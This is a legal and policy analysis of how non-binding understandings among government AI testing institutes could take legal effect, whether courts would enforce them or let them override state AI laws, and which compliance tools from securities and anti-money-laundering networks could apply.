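The EU has the most ways to give the Network's methods legal effect without new legislation. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art." The Act does not specify those protocols, so a well-regarded Network method could be evidence of the state of the art.

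Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The AI Office supervised the drafting of the code, and the Act required it to take international approaches into account. An appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test measures what it claims to measure), external validity (the results hold outside the test setting) and reproducibility (others can repeat the test), as the Network's practice document notes. The Network's advice on separate question sets, realistic conditions and full logs gives companies a practical way to meet these requirements. A company could cite the practice document as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office would not have to accept it.

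European standards organizations can also write a harmonized standard at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott* (2016) that such a standard is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it. Including a Network method in a harmonized standard would give the method its strongest legal effect in Europe, but the standards organizations would have to agree on it first, and it would then be harder to change.

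The Commission's own evaluations are a quicker option. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and under Article 92 it may demand access to a model or appoint independent experts to test it. As a member of the Network, it could start using the common method in these evaluations immediately. The method would then have to withstand legal as well as scientific criticism, because a provider fined because of the results could ask the Court of Justice to review the fine, and its lawyers would examine every weakness in the test. The Network's lack of guidance on interpreting results would then be a serious gap.

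None of these provisions is equivalent to clause C. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and has no general rule requiring companies to give the government 30 days' access before release. Companies that sign the code promise to give the AI Office a safety report around the time of release, but a report is much less useful to testers than access to the model.

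### Britain, South Korea and Japan

Parliament could use any of the three techniques, because Britain has no constitutional rule like the one Bush relied on. British law already refers to foreign requirements. For example, the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers treat goods that meet specified EU rules as meeting British ones. That act deals mainly with physical products, so ministers could hardly use it to require tests of a model offered online.

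The British government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models. That November the then technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make developers' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. In July 2026 AISI still had no regulatory powers of its own. A drafter should check whether the government has introduced a bill since then. Until Parliament passes one, clause C depends on developers' consent in Britain.

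South Korea has gone further with its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, which provides for an AI safety institute under the science ministry. The institute's tasks include research on evaluation methods, work on standards and international cooperation, so clauses A and B fit its statutory role well. The Act separately requires companies with very large models to assess and reduce risks and report the results to the minister, who can specify how they must do so. The minister could therefore make a Network method compulsory without returning to the legislature, and the institute would supply the expertise.

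Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 created a strategy headquarters under the Prime Minister and requires the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the Act has no penalties for those that do not. It does not mention Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up in 2024 within an existing technology agency. The government could quickly add the Network's practices to its guidelines. Companies would then face political pressure to follow them but would have no enforceable duty to do so.

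### Choosing a technique for clause C

The three techniques carry different risks for a rule on AI testing.

| Technique | Speed | Democratic control | Risk of freezing an immature method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the text into a statute | Slow to pass and slow to amend | Strongest, because legislators vote on the exact wording | High for a technical method, low for a simple duty |
| Follow the text as it changes | Slow to pass, then as fast as its members revise it | Weak, unless a domestic official approves each change | Low, unless the members are deadlocked |
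| Require companies to take account of standards | Slow to pass, then as fast as companies revise their frameworks | Legislators choose what companies must explain, and companies choose what they do | Low |

Copying is the best choice for clause C. A 30-day access period does not need regular technical updates, so the main disadvantage of copying hardly matters. A statute that followed the memorandum as it changed could also bind every developer, but it would let the institutes change the period without a vote in the legislature. If developers only had to take account of the 30-day expectation, any of them could still refuse access.

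Existing state law can support a weaker version. A large developer could promise in its published framework to give CAISI or AISI access 30 days before each release. California could then penalize it for breaking that promise, and New York could do the same from January 2027. Both states' definitions of "deploy" exclude access for evaluation, so giving an institute the model early would not trigger the report that companies must publish at release. But a company could remove the promise from its framework as long as it published a justification, and a $1 million fine would do little to deter the largest developers.

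A federal statute would be more dependable. Congress could write:

- A developer shall give CAISI access to a covered model at least 30 days before making the model available to the public.
- CAISI may share its test results with the UK AI Security Institute under written terms that protect confidential information.
- CAISI shall choose its testing methods and may use methods published by the Network.

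The permission to share results would help with clause A by supplying the legal authorization that the Trade Secrets Act requires. CAISI would choose the method, so clause B would stay out of the statute and scientists could keep revising it. Congress would also have to define a covered model, and any threshold based on computing power would need the kind of regular review that California has ordered.

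This wording would not give AISI access to the model itself. Parliament could require developers, including American ones, to provide that access as a condition of offering the model in Britain. A company that objected could release its model elsewhere first, so ministers would have to decide how much delay for British users they would accept.

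## What courts do with a non-binding understanding

A litigant could ask a court to enforce an understanding between AI institutes, for example by ordering CAISI to send AISI a late test result. A litigant could also ask the court to consider the text when it interprets a statute or reviews an official's decision, or to hold that the understanding overrides other law, such as a state AI statute. Courts nearly always refuse to enforce a non-binding text, but some will use it as evidence or context. The American precedents on overriding state law are harder to reconcile with each other, but an AI memorandum has little chance of overriding state law under them.

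### Enforcement and *NRDC v. EPA*

The most useful American precedent on enforcement is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Randolph and Edwards, 2006), a case about a pesticide. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not have to follow decisions that governments had made at meetings under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

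Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil before planting to kill pests. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that developed countries would stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties approved. Congress wrote the Protocol's terms into the Clean Air Act, which let the EPA exempt critical uses only as far as the Protocol allowed.

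The parties settled the details at their meetings. Under Decision IX/6, a country could have an exemption only if it had taken all feasible steps to reduce its use of the chemical and could not meet the need from existing stocks. In February 2003 the United States asked for about 10,000 metric tons for sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked that November and called an extraordinary meeting for March 2004, where they granted 8,942 tons. Of this, 7,659 tons could be new production and consumption, and the remaining 1,283 had to come from stocks. In Decision Ex.I/3, which recorded the exemption, they added that each country "should ensure" that it applied the criteria in Decision IX/6 and took available stocks into account.

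The EPA authorized the full amounts in December 2004. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, objected that the agency had not reduced new production by the full amount of the American stockpile, which seemed to be at least as large as the critical-use allocation for 2005. The EPA had also let other users draw on the stockpile and had not checked whether 8,942 tons was the smallest feasible amount. The agency replied that it had kept to the agreed tonnages and that the rest of the decisions were "hortatory," meaning they encouraged governments but did not bind them.

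NRDC first had to show that the rule injured its members. The court had originally dismissed the case on this point, but it reversed itself after new evidence about the lifetime risk. On the industry's own estimate, the rule gave a person about a 1 in 200,000 chance of nonfatal skin cancer. The judges inferred that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop it. Anyone suing over an AI understanding would also have to show an injury, and the harm from a late test report would be much harder to quantify.

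NRDC then lost on the merits. Judge Raymond Randolph held that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. They were political commitments, which other governments could press in negotiations. Nothing in the Protocol suggested that later decisions would bind domestic courts. It provided only that the parties would decide on a permitted level, which Randolph compared to an "agreement to agree," something courts do not usually enforce even in a contract. The decisions did not help to interpret the treaty either, because it set no conditions for an exemption and so had no unclear wording about them to resolve. When the parties met again to set the 2006 exemptions, after the EPA's rule had taken effect, they neither criticized the United States nor used the Protocol's procedure for noncompliance.

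NRDC's reading would also have raised a constitutional problem. If the decisions were law, either Congress had given lawmaking power to an international body, or the parties could amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. Randolph chose a reading of the statute that avoided deciding whether the Constitution forbids this. He imagined a treaty with Germany and France on saving fossil fuel, followed by a meeting at which the governments' representatives agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. Nobody, he wrote, would say that their agreement had made American law. The journal case note *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017) treats the constitutional passage as dicta, remarks that were not necessary to the result.

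Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the outcome but stressed that the holding was narrow. He left open whether American courts must follow the judgments of an international tribunal when the United States has promised by treaty to accept them. He also thought the case would have been different if the parties' decisions had clarified an ambiguous treaty term.

A week after the ruling, the international law blog post *NRDC v. EPA* (Opinio Juris, 2006) questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments. The doubt is reasonable, since the Protocol itself assigned decisions on exemptions to the parties. But an AI memorandum lacks the features that made NRDC's claim arguable. No ratified treaty underlies it, Congress has not told CAISI to act consistently with it, and a well-drafted text disclaims any obligation. Randolph left the executive free to limit its own conduct through international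 arrangements, provided it stays within statutes and treaties. CAISI may therefore follow clause A and share test results within 14 days, but a court will not make it do so.

Congress could change that by statute. The Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include later "adjustments" by its parties, but both sides in the case accepted that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments. If the Protocol's parties had used the adjustment procedure, NRDC could have relied on the Act, although the EPA could still have raised the constitutional objection.

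### Interpretation and review

American courts give a non-binding text only limited weight when they interpret other law. Since 1804 they have interpreted statutes, where possible, in a way that does not violate international law. That rule does not apply to a non-binding memorandum, because ignoring one does not violate international law. A non-binding text may carry more weight if it clarifies a treaty. Edwards discussed *Day v. Trans World Airlines* (1975), which arose from a terrorist attack on passengers waiting to board a flight. An appeals court held that the passengers were already "embarking" under the Warsaw Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. It relied partly on a 1966 agreement among the world's major airlines that showed a shared aim of protecting passengers. Edwards noted that the decision had since attracted criticism.

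UK courts have more ways to use such a text. A clear and unqualified promise by a public body can create a legitimate expectation. Courts can then require the body to consult people first or, in some cases, to keep its promise. A memorandum between governments is a poor source of such a promise because it is addressed to the other government and the words "intend to" qualify the commitment. Published policy statements are a better source. In *Abbasi* (2002), the family of a British citizen held at Guantánamo Bay wanted the Foreign Office to intervene with the United States. The Court of Appeal held that the government's published statements entitled the detainee to have the request considered, but not to any particular result. If AISI publicly announced that it would consult developers before sharing their results abroad, a developer could probably insist on being consulted.

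A claimant can also argue that an official failed to take the understanding into account. *Friends of the Earth* (2020), the Supreme Court case on a third runway at Heathrow Airport, shows how difficult this is. Campaigners argued that the minister had not properly considered the Paris Agreement, a climate treaty that the UK had ratified but Parliament had not made part of domestic law. The court held that if a statute does not mention a consideration, a minister must take it into account only if it is so obviously relevant that ignoring it would be irrational. It also found that the minister had considered the treaty. A minister who wrote testing rules without considering a method that AISI had agreed with CAISI might risk losing such a claim, but a paragraph explaining why the method was unsuitable would normally be enough to avoid this.

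The most instructive British case is *AAA (Syria) and others v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2023), in which the Supreme Court considered the UK's 2022 memorandum with Rwanda. Under its express terms, the memorandum was not binding in international law, gave individuals no rights and could not be reviewed by any court, so the judges did not enforce it. But the government had relied on Rwanda's assurances in the memorandum and two accompanying diplomatic notes to show that it could lawfully send asylum seekers there. Sending them there was unlawful if there were substantial grounds for believing that Rwanda might return refugees to countries where they faced persecution. The court therefore had to decide how far it could trust the assurances.

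The lower court had deferred to the government's expertise in judging the promises of a friendly state and would have rejected its view only on "compelling evidence to the contrary." The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake and that judges must assess the risk themselves. It gave weight to the government's opinion but also to evidence from the UN refugee agency, which showed that Rwanda's asylum committee had rejected every claim by Afghans, Syrians and Yemenis from 2020 to 2022. Rwanda had also given Israel similar undertakings under an agreement from 2013 to 2018, but had then secretly moved asylum seekers to Uganda. The court unanimously held the policy unlawful. Goodwin-Gill's *Introductory Note to R (AAA (Syria) and Others) v. Secretary of State* recounts that the government then replaced the memorandum with a treaty and secured new legislation on Rwanda's safety.

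Judges can therefore examine a memorandum as evidence even if one of its clauses rules out taking disputes over it to court. Suppose AISI defended sending a developer's confidential results to CAISI by citing an American assurance that they would stay secret. If the developer's claim depended on whether that assurance was reliable, a British court could look at how CAISI had treated earlier material. The court would probably defer to the government more than the judges did in the Rwanda case, where human rights law required them to make their own assessment. AISI would still be wise to record how its partners handle what it sends them.

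In the EU, judges have a firmer duty to consider some non-binding texts. *Grimaldi* (1989) concerned a worker who wanted a Belgian public fund to recognize his hand disorder as an occupational disease. The disorder was not on Belgium's list of such diseases, so he relied on two formal but non-binding recommendations from the European Commission. The Court of Justice held that the recommendations gave him no enforceable rights, but that national courts had to consider them, especially where they helped to interpret national measures implementing them or supplemented binding European law.

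*Grimaldi* covers acts of the EU's own institutions, so it would not apply to a memorandum between the AI Office and CAISI. The Commission could make it apply by adopting the common method in clause B as a recommendation. A national court hearing a claim for damages over a badly tested model might then have to consider the method. A member state would find it hard to challenge the recommendation. In *Belgium v. Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice refused to review a recommendation on online gambling because it was not binding.

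Australia's High Court went furthest in *Teoh* (1995), although the text in that case was a ratified treaty. Immigration officials had refused a Malaysian man permission to stay because of his heroin convictions, although he had young children in Australia. Parliament had not made the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child part of Australian law, but the majority held that the government had created a legitimate expectation by ratifying it. Officials were expected to treat the children's best interests as a primary consideration, and they could decide otherwise only after warning the people affected and hearing their case.

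A claimant could try to extend *Teoh* to the memorandum that Britain and Australia signed in May 2026, but the argument would be weak. The judges in *Teoh* relied on ratification as a serious statement to the world and to the Australian people, and they accepted that the executive could prevent the expectation by indicating otherwise, as a disclaimer does. In *Lam* (2003), High Court judges also criticized the reasoning in *Teoh*, so a lower court is unlikely to apply it to a text with less legal weight than a treaty.

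### Whether an understanding can override a state AI law

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law, but it does not mention memoranda. An understanding could therefore preempt a state AI law only through the President's power over foreign relations, and the Supreme Court's two main decisions on that power support different conclusions.

*Garamendi* (2003) is the decision that supports the argument for preemption. Many Jewish families in Europe bought life insurance before the Second World War, and insurers often failed to pay after the Holocaust. A California law of 1999 required insurers doing business in the state to disclose the policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe from 1920 to 1945, or lose their licenses. The federal government preferred a voluntary approach and made executive agreements with Germany and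 Austria that sent insurance claims to an international commission, which worked with the insurers. Stuart Eizenstat, a senior Treasury official, wrote to California's governor and insurance commissioner that the law threatened these efforts. The commissioner announced that he would enforce the law fully, and insurers sued.

Justice David Souter's majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, acknowledged that the agreements contained no preemption clause. The Court still struck down California's law, by five votes to four, because it found that the law clearly conflicted with a consistent presidential policy. Souter wrote that California was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves." He found the policy in the agreements, as well as in Eizenstat's letters, officials' testimony to Congress and a joint statement with Switzerland. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg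 objected in dissent that no executive agreement or other formal statement of foreign policy disapproved of such state laws, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Supreme Court Rejects Calif. Holocaust Disclosure Law* (2003).

Five years later, in *Medellín* (2008), the Court rejected a presidential attempt to override state law. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder, and officials had not told him of his treaty right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must reconsider his case and those of other Mexicans. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply, even though Texas procedure barred Medellín's claim.

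The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the ruling was binding on the United States in international law and that the President's reasons for complying were "plainly compelling." But the treaties behind the ruling did not make it domestic law, and only Congress could do that. The Court also refused to treat the memorandum as an exercise of the President's power to settle claims with foreign countries, which supported the agreements in *Garamendi*. It did not rule out every presidential act that sets aside state law. The two cases can be reconciled because Bush was trying to turn an international obligation into a rule for state courts, while the agreements in *Garamendi* followed a long practice of settling wartime claims.

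#### California's link with Quebec

A more recent case concerned a state's own arrangement with a foreign government. California limits greenhouse gas emissions by making companies surrender a permit for each ton they emit. In 2013 it agreed with Quebec that companies in either place could use permits from the other. President Trump announced in 2017 that he would withdraw the United States from the Paris Agreement and seek a better deal, and in 2019 his administration sued California over its arrangement with Quebec.

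In *United States v. California* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the federal arguments. Judge William Shubb first considered whether the program conflicted with a federal foreign policy. He held that such a policy must be clear and express. The administration's intention to negotiate a better deal did not meet that standard because it was a strategy for reaching a policy, and the administration could not identify the policy itself.

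A state can also intrude on foreign affairs without conflicting with any express policy. Shubb asked whether the law fell outside traditional state responsibilities and whether it had more than an incidental effect on federal power. He found that California had gone beyond its traditional role by helping to create an international carbon market. But the federal government had no evidence that the program had weakened the President's ability to negotiate, so its argument failed on this ground too.

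He contrasted the case with *Crosby* (2000), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law against buying from companies that did business with Burma. Trading partners had protested that law, and Japan and the European Union had brought complaints in the World Trade Organization. Federal officials had consistently reported that the law complicated their diplomacy. Congress had also passed a statute giving the President flexible control over sanctions on Burma.

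Shubb's ruling does not bind other courts, but it suggests that a state could make its own modest arrangement with AISI. States already have more than four hundred agreements with Canadian provinces. In an earlier ruling in the same case, Shubb rejected claims that the Quebec agreement violated the constitutional clauses restricting states' treaties and compacts. He noted that either side could effectively withdraw at any time, which would also be true under a non-binding memorandum.

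#### The federal challenge to Colorado's law

The federal government's known challenge to a state AI law does not rely on foreign-affairs preemption. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 called for challenges to such laws, and the Attorney General created a task force to bring them (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). The order allowed the task force to rely on interstate commerce, preemption or other legal theories, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

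In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, this was apparently the department's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department said the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* reports the same federal claim and adds that xAI relied on free speech and interstate commerce.

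In the complaint, federal lawyers did raise one international concern, that the law endangered the country's position as "the global AI leader," according to *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI in effort to block Colorado AI* (Prentzel, 2026). But a wish to lead an industry is even less specific than the wish for a better climate deal that Shubb found insufficient. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had repealed the law by July, so the case is unlikely to produce a useful ruling on preemption.

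The department may still use the foreign-affairs argument against an AI law. It made that argument in 2025 when it sued New York and Vermont over laws that charge fossil-fuel companies for climate damage. A lawyer advising on a state AI law should therefore check for new filings.

#### The arguments for and against preemption

A federal lawyer arguing for preemption would begin with the kinds of evidence Souter accepted in *Garamendi*. A joint statement with Switzerland helped to prove presidential policy in that case, so a memorandum with Britain could do the same even though it creates no obligations. The memorandum and Executive Order 14409, which disclaims mandatory licensing, could together show a consistent policy of working with developers by agreement. A state that required developers to hand over models would be compelling cooperation that the President had chosen to seek voluntarily.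 The argument would be stronger if British ministers complained that the state law had made developers less willing to cooperate with AISI. The lawyer could also cite Souter's statement that Congress's silence did not mean it disapproved of the President's policy.

The opposing argument is considerably stronger, because an AI memorandum lacks most of what persuaded the Court in *Garamendi*.

| Point | *Garamendi* | UK-US memorandum of 2025 |
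|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Executive agreements, supported by letters and statements | A text that disclaims all legal obligations |
| Subject | Wartime claims, which Presidents had long settled alone | Research and testing of commercial technology |
| State law in question | Singled out old policies that European companies had sold in Europe | Would probably apply to all large developers doing business in the state |
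| State's interest | Weak, in the Court's view | Protecting its own residents from dangerous products |
| Position on state laws | Senior officials objected to this law by name | The item on the institutes contains no objection to state laws |

The Supreme Court also held in *Medellín* that the President could not override Texas law to carry out a binding international ruling, so he can hardly override California law to carry out a non-binding understanding. Congress has not been entirely silent about state AI laws either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill.

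Law firms advising companies are similarly skeptical that the administration can preempt state law without Congress. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that the administration is relying on litigation and presidential power, not a preemption statute, and that creating the task force did not displace any state law. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* describes the administration's theories as "powerful in the abstract but fragile or untested in application."

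Some state laws would not conflict with voluntary testing even if courts read *Garamendi* broadly. For example, a company can publish the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and still give CAISI and AISI access by agreement. A state law requiring access for state testers would be easier to challenge as preempted, because it would replace the voluntary approach with a compulsory one.

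#### Wording that would help

A memorandum that is to support preemption has to contain the express policy that was missing in the Quebec case. The drafter could borrow from the joint statement with Switzerland, in which the United States promised to ask state legislatures to hold back:

- The policy of the United States Government is that developers give government testers access to unreleased models only by agreement. It considers that state laws requiring such access would obstruct its cooperation with the United Kingdom, and it intends to ask states not to adopt or enforce them.

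The proposed wording would make it easier to prove a conflict, especially if senior officials repeated the position and could show actual harm to the cooperation. It would not overcome *Medellín*, because the memorandum would still create no law. Britain would also have little reason to sign it, because it might want to require access itself one day. A binding executive agreement that expressly preempted state laws would be stronger. Souter wrote that such a clause would have made the issue in *Garamendi* "straightforward," but he was describing valid agreements on a subject that Presidents had long handled. The President may lack the power to make one about domestic product safety without Congress, a doubt that a statute would avoid.

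### Three claims based on the sample clauses

Clause A states an intention to share test results within 14 days. If CAISI were 30 days late with a result and AISI asked an American court to order delivery, the court would almost certainly dismiss the case. Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), judges can order an agency to act only when the law requires a specific action, and a stated intention is not a legal requirement. Britain would have to raise the delay with the Commerce Department or through diplomats.

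**Clause B.** AISI publishes a policy of testing every model with the common method. It then tests one company's model differently without explanation, and DSIT relies on the poor result to advise other departments against using the model. The company has a reasonable chance of winning in a British court, because the Supreme Court held in *Mandalia* (2015) that a public body must follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to. The likely remedy is a new decision, which could go against the company again. If the company could cite only the memorandum, because AISI had not published the policy, it would probably lose.

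**Clause C.** If a state required developers to give state testers 60 days' access before release, a developer might argue that clause C, under which the institutes expect 30 days' access, preempts the state law. The argument would probably fail, because clause C does not state a policy against longer or compulsory access and the developer could comply with both. A better argument would be that the state law places an excessive burden on interstate commerce.

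## How compliance is secured without legal sanctions

AISI cannot go to court over a late test result from CAISI, so it can only complain, send less in return or stop cooperating. Financial regulators have worked under the same limits for decades and have found ways to make sure that breaking a commitment has consequences, but the AI institutes use few of them. Two disputes between the US and UK governments, in 2025 and 2026, tested their understandings, and officials outside the institutes made the decisions in both.

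### The means that networks use

A network can admit only agencies that already have the powers the members expect to use. It can monitor members, for instance by recording how many requests each one answers and how quickly. Peer review is more thorough, because officials from other members read a country's rules, interview the agency's staff and write a report.

Publishing compliance grades adds outside pressure, though a powerful member can leave its rules unchanged despite a bad grade. The Basel Committee grades how closely its members' banking rules follow its accords. In December 2014 it found the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant," partly because they exempted some derivatives trades from a capital charge. EU law still contains such exemptions.

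Exclusion is the harshest measure. The Kimberley Process removed the Republic of Congo in 2004 because the country could not explain where its exported diamonds came from, and readmitted it in 2007. The threat was serious because an excluded country loses its legal buyers in every participating country. Exclusion from a network is a weak threat if members gain little from belonging to it.

All these ways of securing compliance therefore depend on mutual benefit. Cooperation is easiest on a common technical standard, because each member wants to do what the others do. It is harder in an exchange of information, since a member can accept reports and send none back, although its partner can retaliate by withholding its own. It is hardest when one government's gain is another's loss.

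### Why networks succeed and when they fail

Anne-Marie Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004) gives the best-known account of why networks of officials work. The officials cannot give one another orders, so they rely on information, persuasion and personal ties. But each of them has authority at home. A securities regulator who is convinced by her foreign colleagues, for example, can use her own legal powers to carry out what they discussed.

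Slaughter thinks networks could use this influence more deliberately by making members care about their reputations, teaching them shared professional norms and setting clear criteria for joining and staying. She compares pooling information to Weight Watchers, because members who report their results to one another begin to regulate themselves. She generalizes from clusters of examples and concedes that she cannot support her claims systematically.

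Many of those examples come from Kal Raustiala's 2002 study of securities, antitrust and environmental regulators. He found that networks help strong regulators export their rules to weaker ones. American agencies trained hundreds of foreign officials, largely in American methods, and many of those officials had asked for the training because they were building a regulator from nothing. Raustiala also pointed to network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. In his view, how far countries converge on one model depends on how much regulatory power is concentrated in one agency.

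Pierre-Hugues Verdier disagreed in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), which examined banking, securities and antitrust. He argued that regulators answer to their own governments, legislatures and industries, so professional ties give way when domestic interests conflict. Networks also have few ways to monitor members or settle who bears the burden of a common rule. On his account, they work well where everyone gains from coordination and badly where members have a strong reason to cheat or disagree about how to divide the gains.

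Persuasion among experts alone can't explain why France, Germany and Japan joined the Basel Accord in 1988. The United States and Britain, which had large financial centers, had put pressure on them by agreeing on capital rules between themselves and threatening to apply those rules to foreign banks in their markets.

Gadinis (2015), in *Three Pathways to Global Standards*, distinguishes networks by whether private experts, regulators or ministry officials control them, and he expects each type's standards to spread differently. His examples are, respectively, the body that writes international accounting standards, the securities regulators' organization, and the ministries that fight money laundering. In his theory, each country that joins a network gives those still outside a stronger material incentive to join.

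These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Slaughter and Raustiala mostly describe officials who wanted the same thing but lacked the skills or laws to do it, while Verdier focuses more on governments that wanted different things. The sample clauses cover both situations. Clause B, the common testing method, mainly requires coordination. Clause A, sharing results within 14 days, is an exchange in which each side can punish the other for failing to comply. Clause C, early access to models, can lead governments to compete to see a dangerous capability first.

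Gadinis's distinction also matters for the institutes. AISI is part of a ministry, and CAISI is under the Commerce Secretary's direction. Their scientists may behave like members of a regulator network, sharing methods and protecting their reputations, but ministers and the White House can overrule them at any time.

### The securities regulators' memorandum

A fraudster in one country can trade through a broker in another and keep the profits in a third, so investigators need records from abroad. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began signing bilateral memoranda with foreign agencies in the 1980s to obtain such records. According to Slaughter, if a foreign agency lacked the power to do what a memorandum described, the SEC generally asked it to obtain legislation granting that power. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the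 agencies that police stock markets, recommended the same practice to its members.

The 2002 multilateral memorandum of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) creates no legally binding obligations and does not override domestic law, by its own terms. But an agency can sign only after showing that its own law already lets it obtain and share bank and brokerage records, find out who really owns an account and take statements from witnesses. The applicant answers a detailed questionnaire and supplies its statutes. Officials from other agencies check the answers, and the chairs of IOSCO's main committees decide as a group whether the applicant can sign.

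This procedure reverses the usual order, in which a government makes an international commitment first and changes its law later, if at all. Applicants that fail have to go back to their legislatures for the missing powers. At first, IOSCO kept a separate list of members that had committed to seeking those powers. In 2013 it began publishing the names of members that had still not signed, and it later restricted their role in running the organization.

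About 130 agencies have signed the memorandum. Signatories made 56 requests for help under it in 2003 and more than 3,000 a year by the mid-2010s. The figures do not measure how many answers were prompt or complete, but agencies would be unlikely to keep sending requests if nobody answered them. If a signatory stops helping, the memorandum provides for a series of responses that can end in suspension or removal.

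IOSCO has done less well on subjects that divide its members. In the early 1990s it tried to agree with the Basel Committee on how much capital securities firms should hold, but the effort collapsed, largely because the SEC would not accept a standard lower than its own. The same agencies that readily exchanged evidence could not agree on a rule that would have cost some countries' firms more than others', which closely fits Verdier's argument.

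### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Gadinis recounts that these governments were not fully satisfied with a 1988 UN convention on drug trafficking because it set up no institutions to involve banks in preventing money laundering. The FATF's 40 Recommendations are not legally binding. The FATF has about 40 members, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, most through regional bodies.

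Teams of officials from other countries evaluate each country in turn. They rate its laws against every FATF Recommendation on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant, and separately rate whether the system works in practice, for instance whether prosecutors win cases and seize money. The FATF's members discuss the report in a full meeting and publish it. A country with poor results usually has a year to improve before the FATF considers putting it on a public list.

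The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) keeps two lists of countries, informally called the gray list and the black list. Countries on the gray list have agreed on an action plan and report on their progress. For countries on the black list, which has included Iran and North Korea for years, the FATF calls on governments to apply extra checks or countermeasures, which they carry out under their own laws. Banks often go further than the law requires, because customers in listed countries bring more paperwork and a higher risk of fines.

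The IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021) estimated that gray-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. The exact figure is open to doubt because listed countries often have other economic troubles, whose effects the paper tried to separate out. But the estimated effect is large enough to explain why finance ministers take the list seriously. South Africa, itself an FATF member, passed a broad amendment to its financial crime laws in December 2022 to avoid the gray list. The FATF listed it two months later anyway and removed it in October 2025, after the country had completed its action plan.

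In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 percent of the countries evaluated had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent in 2012. Results in practice were much weaker. Peer reviewers can confirm that a parliament has passed a statute much more easily than they can tell whether officials use it well.

The United States is the FATF's strongest member and has been the hardest to discipline. In 2016 reviewers rated it non-compliant on disclosing who really owns companies, but the FATF did not put it on a list. Congress passed a disclosure law in 2021, and the FATF raised the rating in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the law's disclosure requirement. The reviews probably helped the law's supporters in Congress, but they did not stop a later administration from abandoning most of the law.

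### What the AI Network has and lacks

The Network's joint tests are the closest it has come to peer review. In the first, held in 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on whether it invented facts about a text it was given, and on its performance in several languages. Later exercises added more languages and AI agents. Although the tests evaluate models, an institute that gets a different score from its partners on the same test has to explain why. This is a mild form of the pressure Slaughter describes, and it works best on scientists who care what their colleagues think of them.

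The consensus documents work in a similar way, because an institute that ignores published practice can expect questions at the next meeting. But nobody reviews or grades how well members follow the documents.

| Means | IOSCO memorandum | FATF | AI Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening before entry | Proof of specified legal powers | Political commitment and an evaluation | Selection by the founding governments |
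| Monitoring | By a group of signatories | Regular progress reports | No published system |
| Peer review | Of each applicant's laws | Of laws and results in every country | Joint tests of models, but no review of members |
| Published ratings | Lists of who has signed and who has not | Ratings for each standard, and two lists | None |
| Exclusion | Suspension or removal | Countermeasures against listed countries | No published procedure |
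| Main benefit of taking part | Evidence from abroad | Normal access to international banking | Shared methods and expertise |

The Network could not simply copy the FATF. The FATF's listing of a country works because banks react to it, and buyers of AI models have no similar reason to care whether a country's institute follows good testing practice. Reviews would also fall mostly on institutes with few staff and no regulatory powers, while the decisions that matter most to the other members are made in the United States.

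IOSCO's entry test suits clause A better. Before two institutes agreed to exchange results, each would show in writing that it could lawfully send a developer's information abroad and keep a partner's information secret. CAISI would have to produce developers' consent to disclosure, and AISI would have to explain how it handles freedom of information requests. Some members of the Network would fail at first, so it would be sensible to apply the test only to members that want to exchange confidential results and leave the rest of the Network's work open to all.

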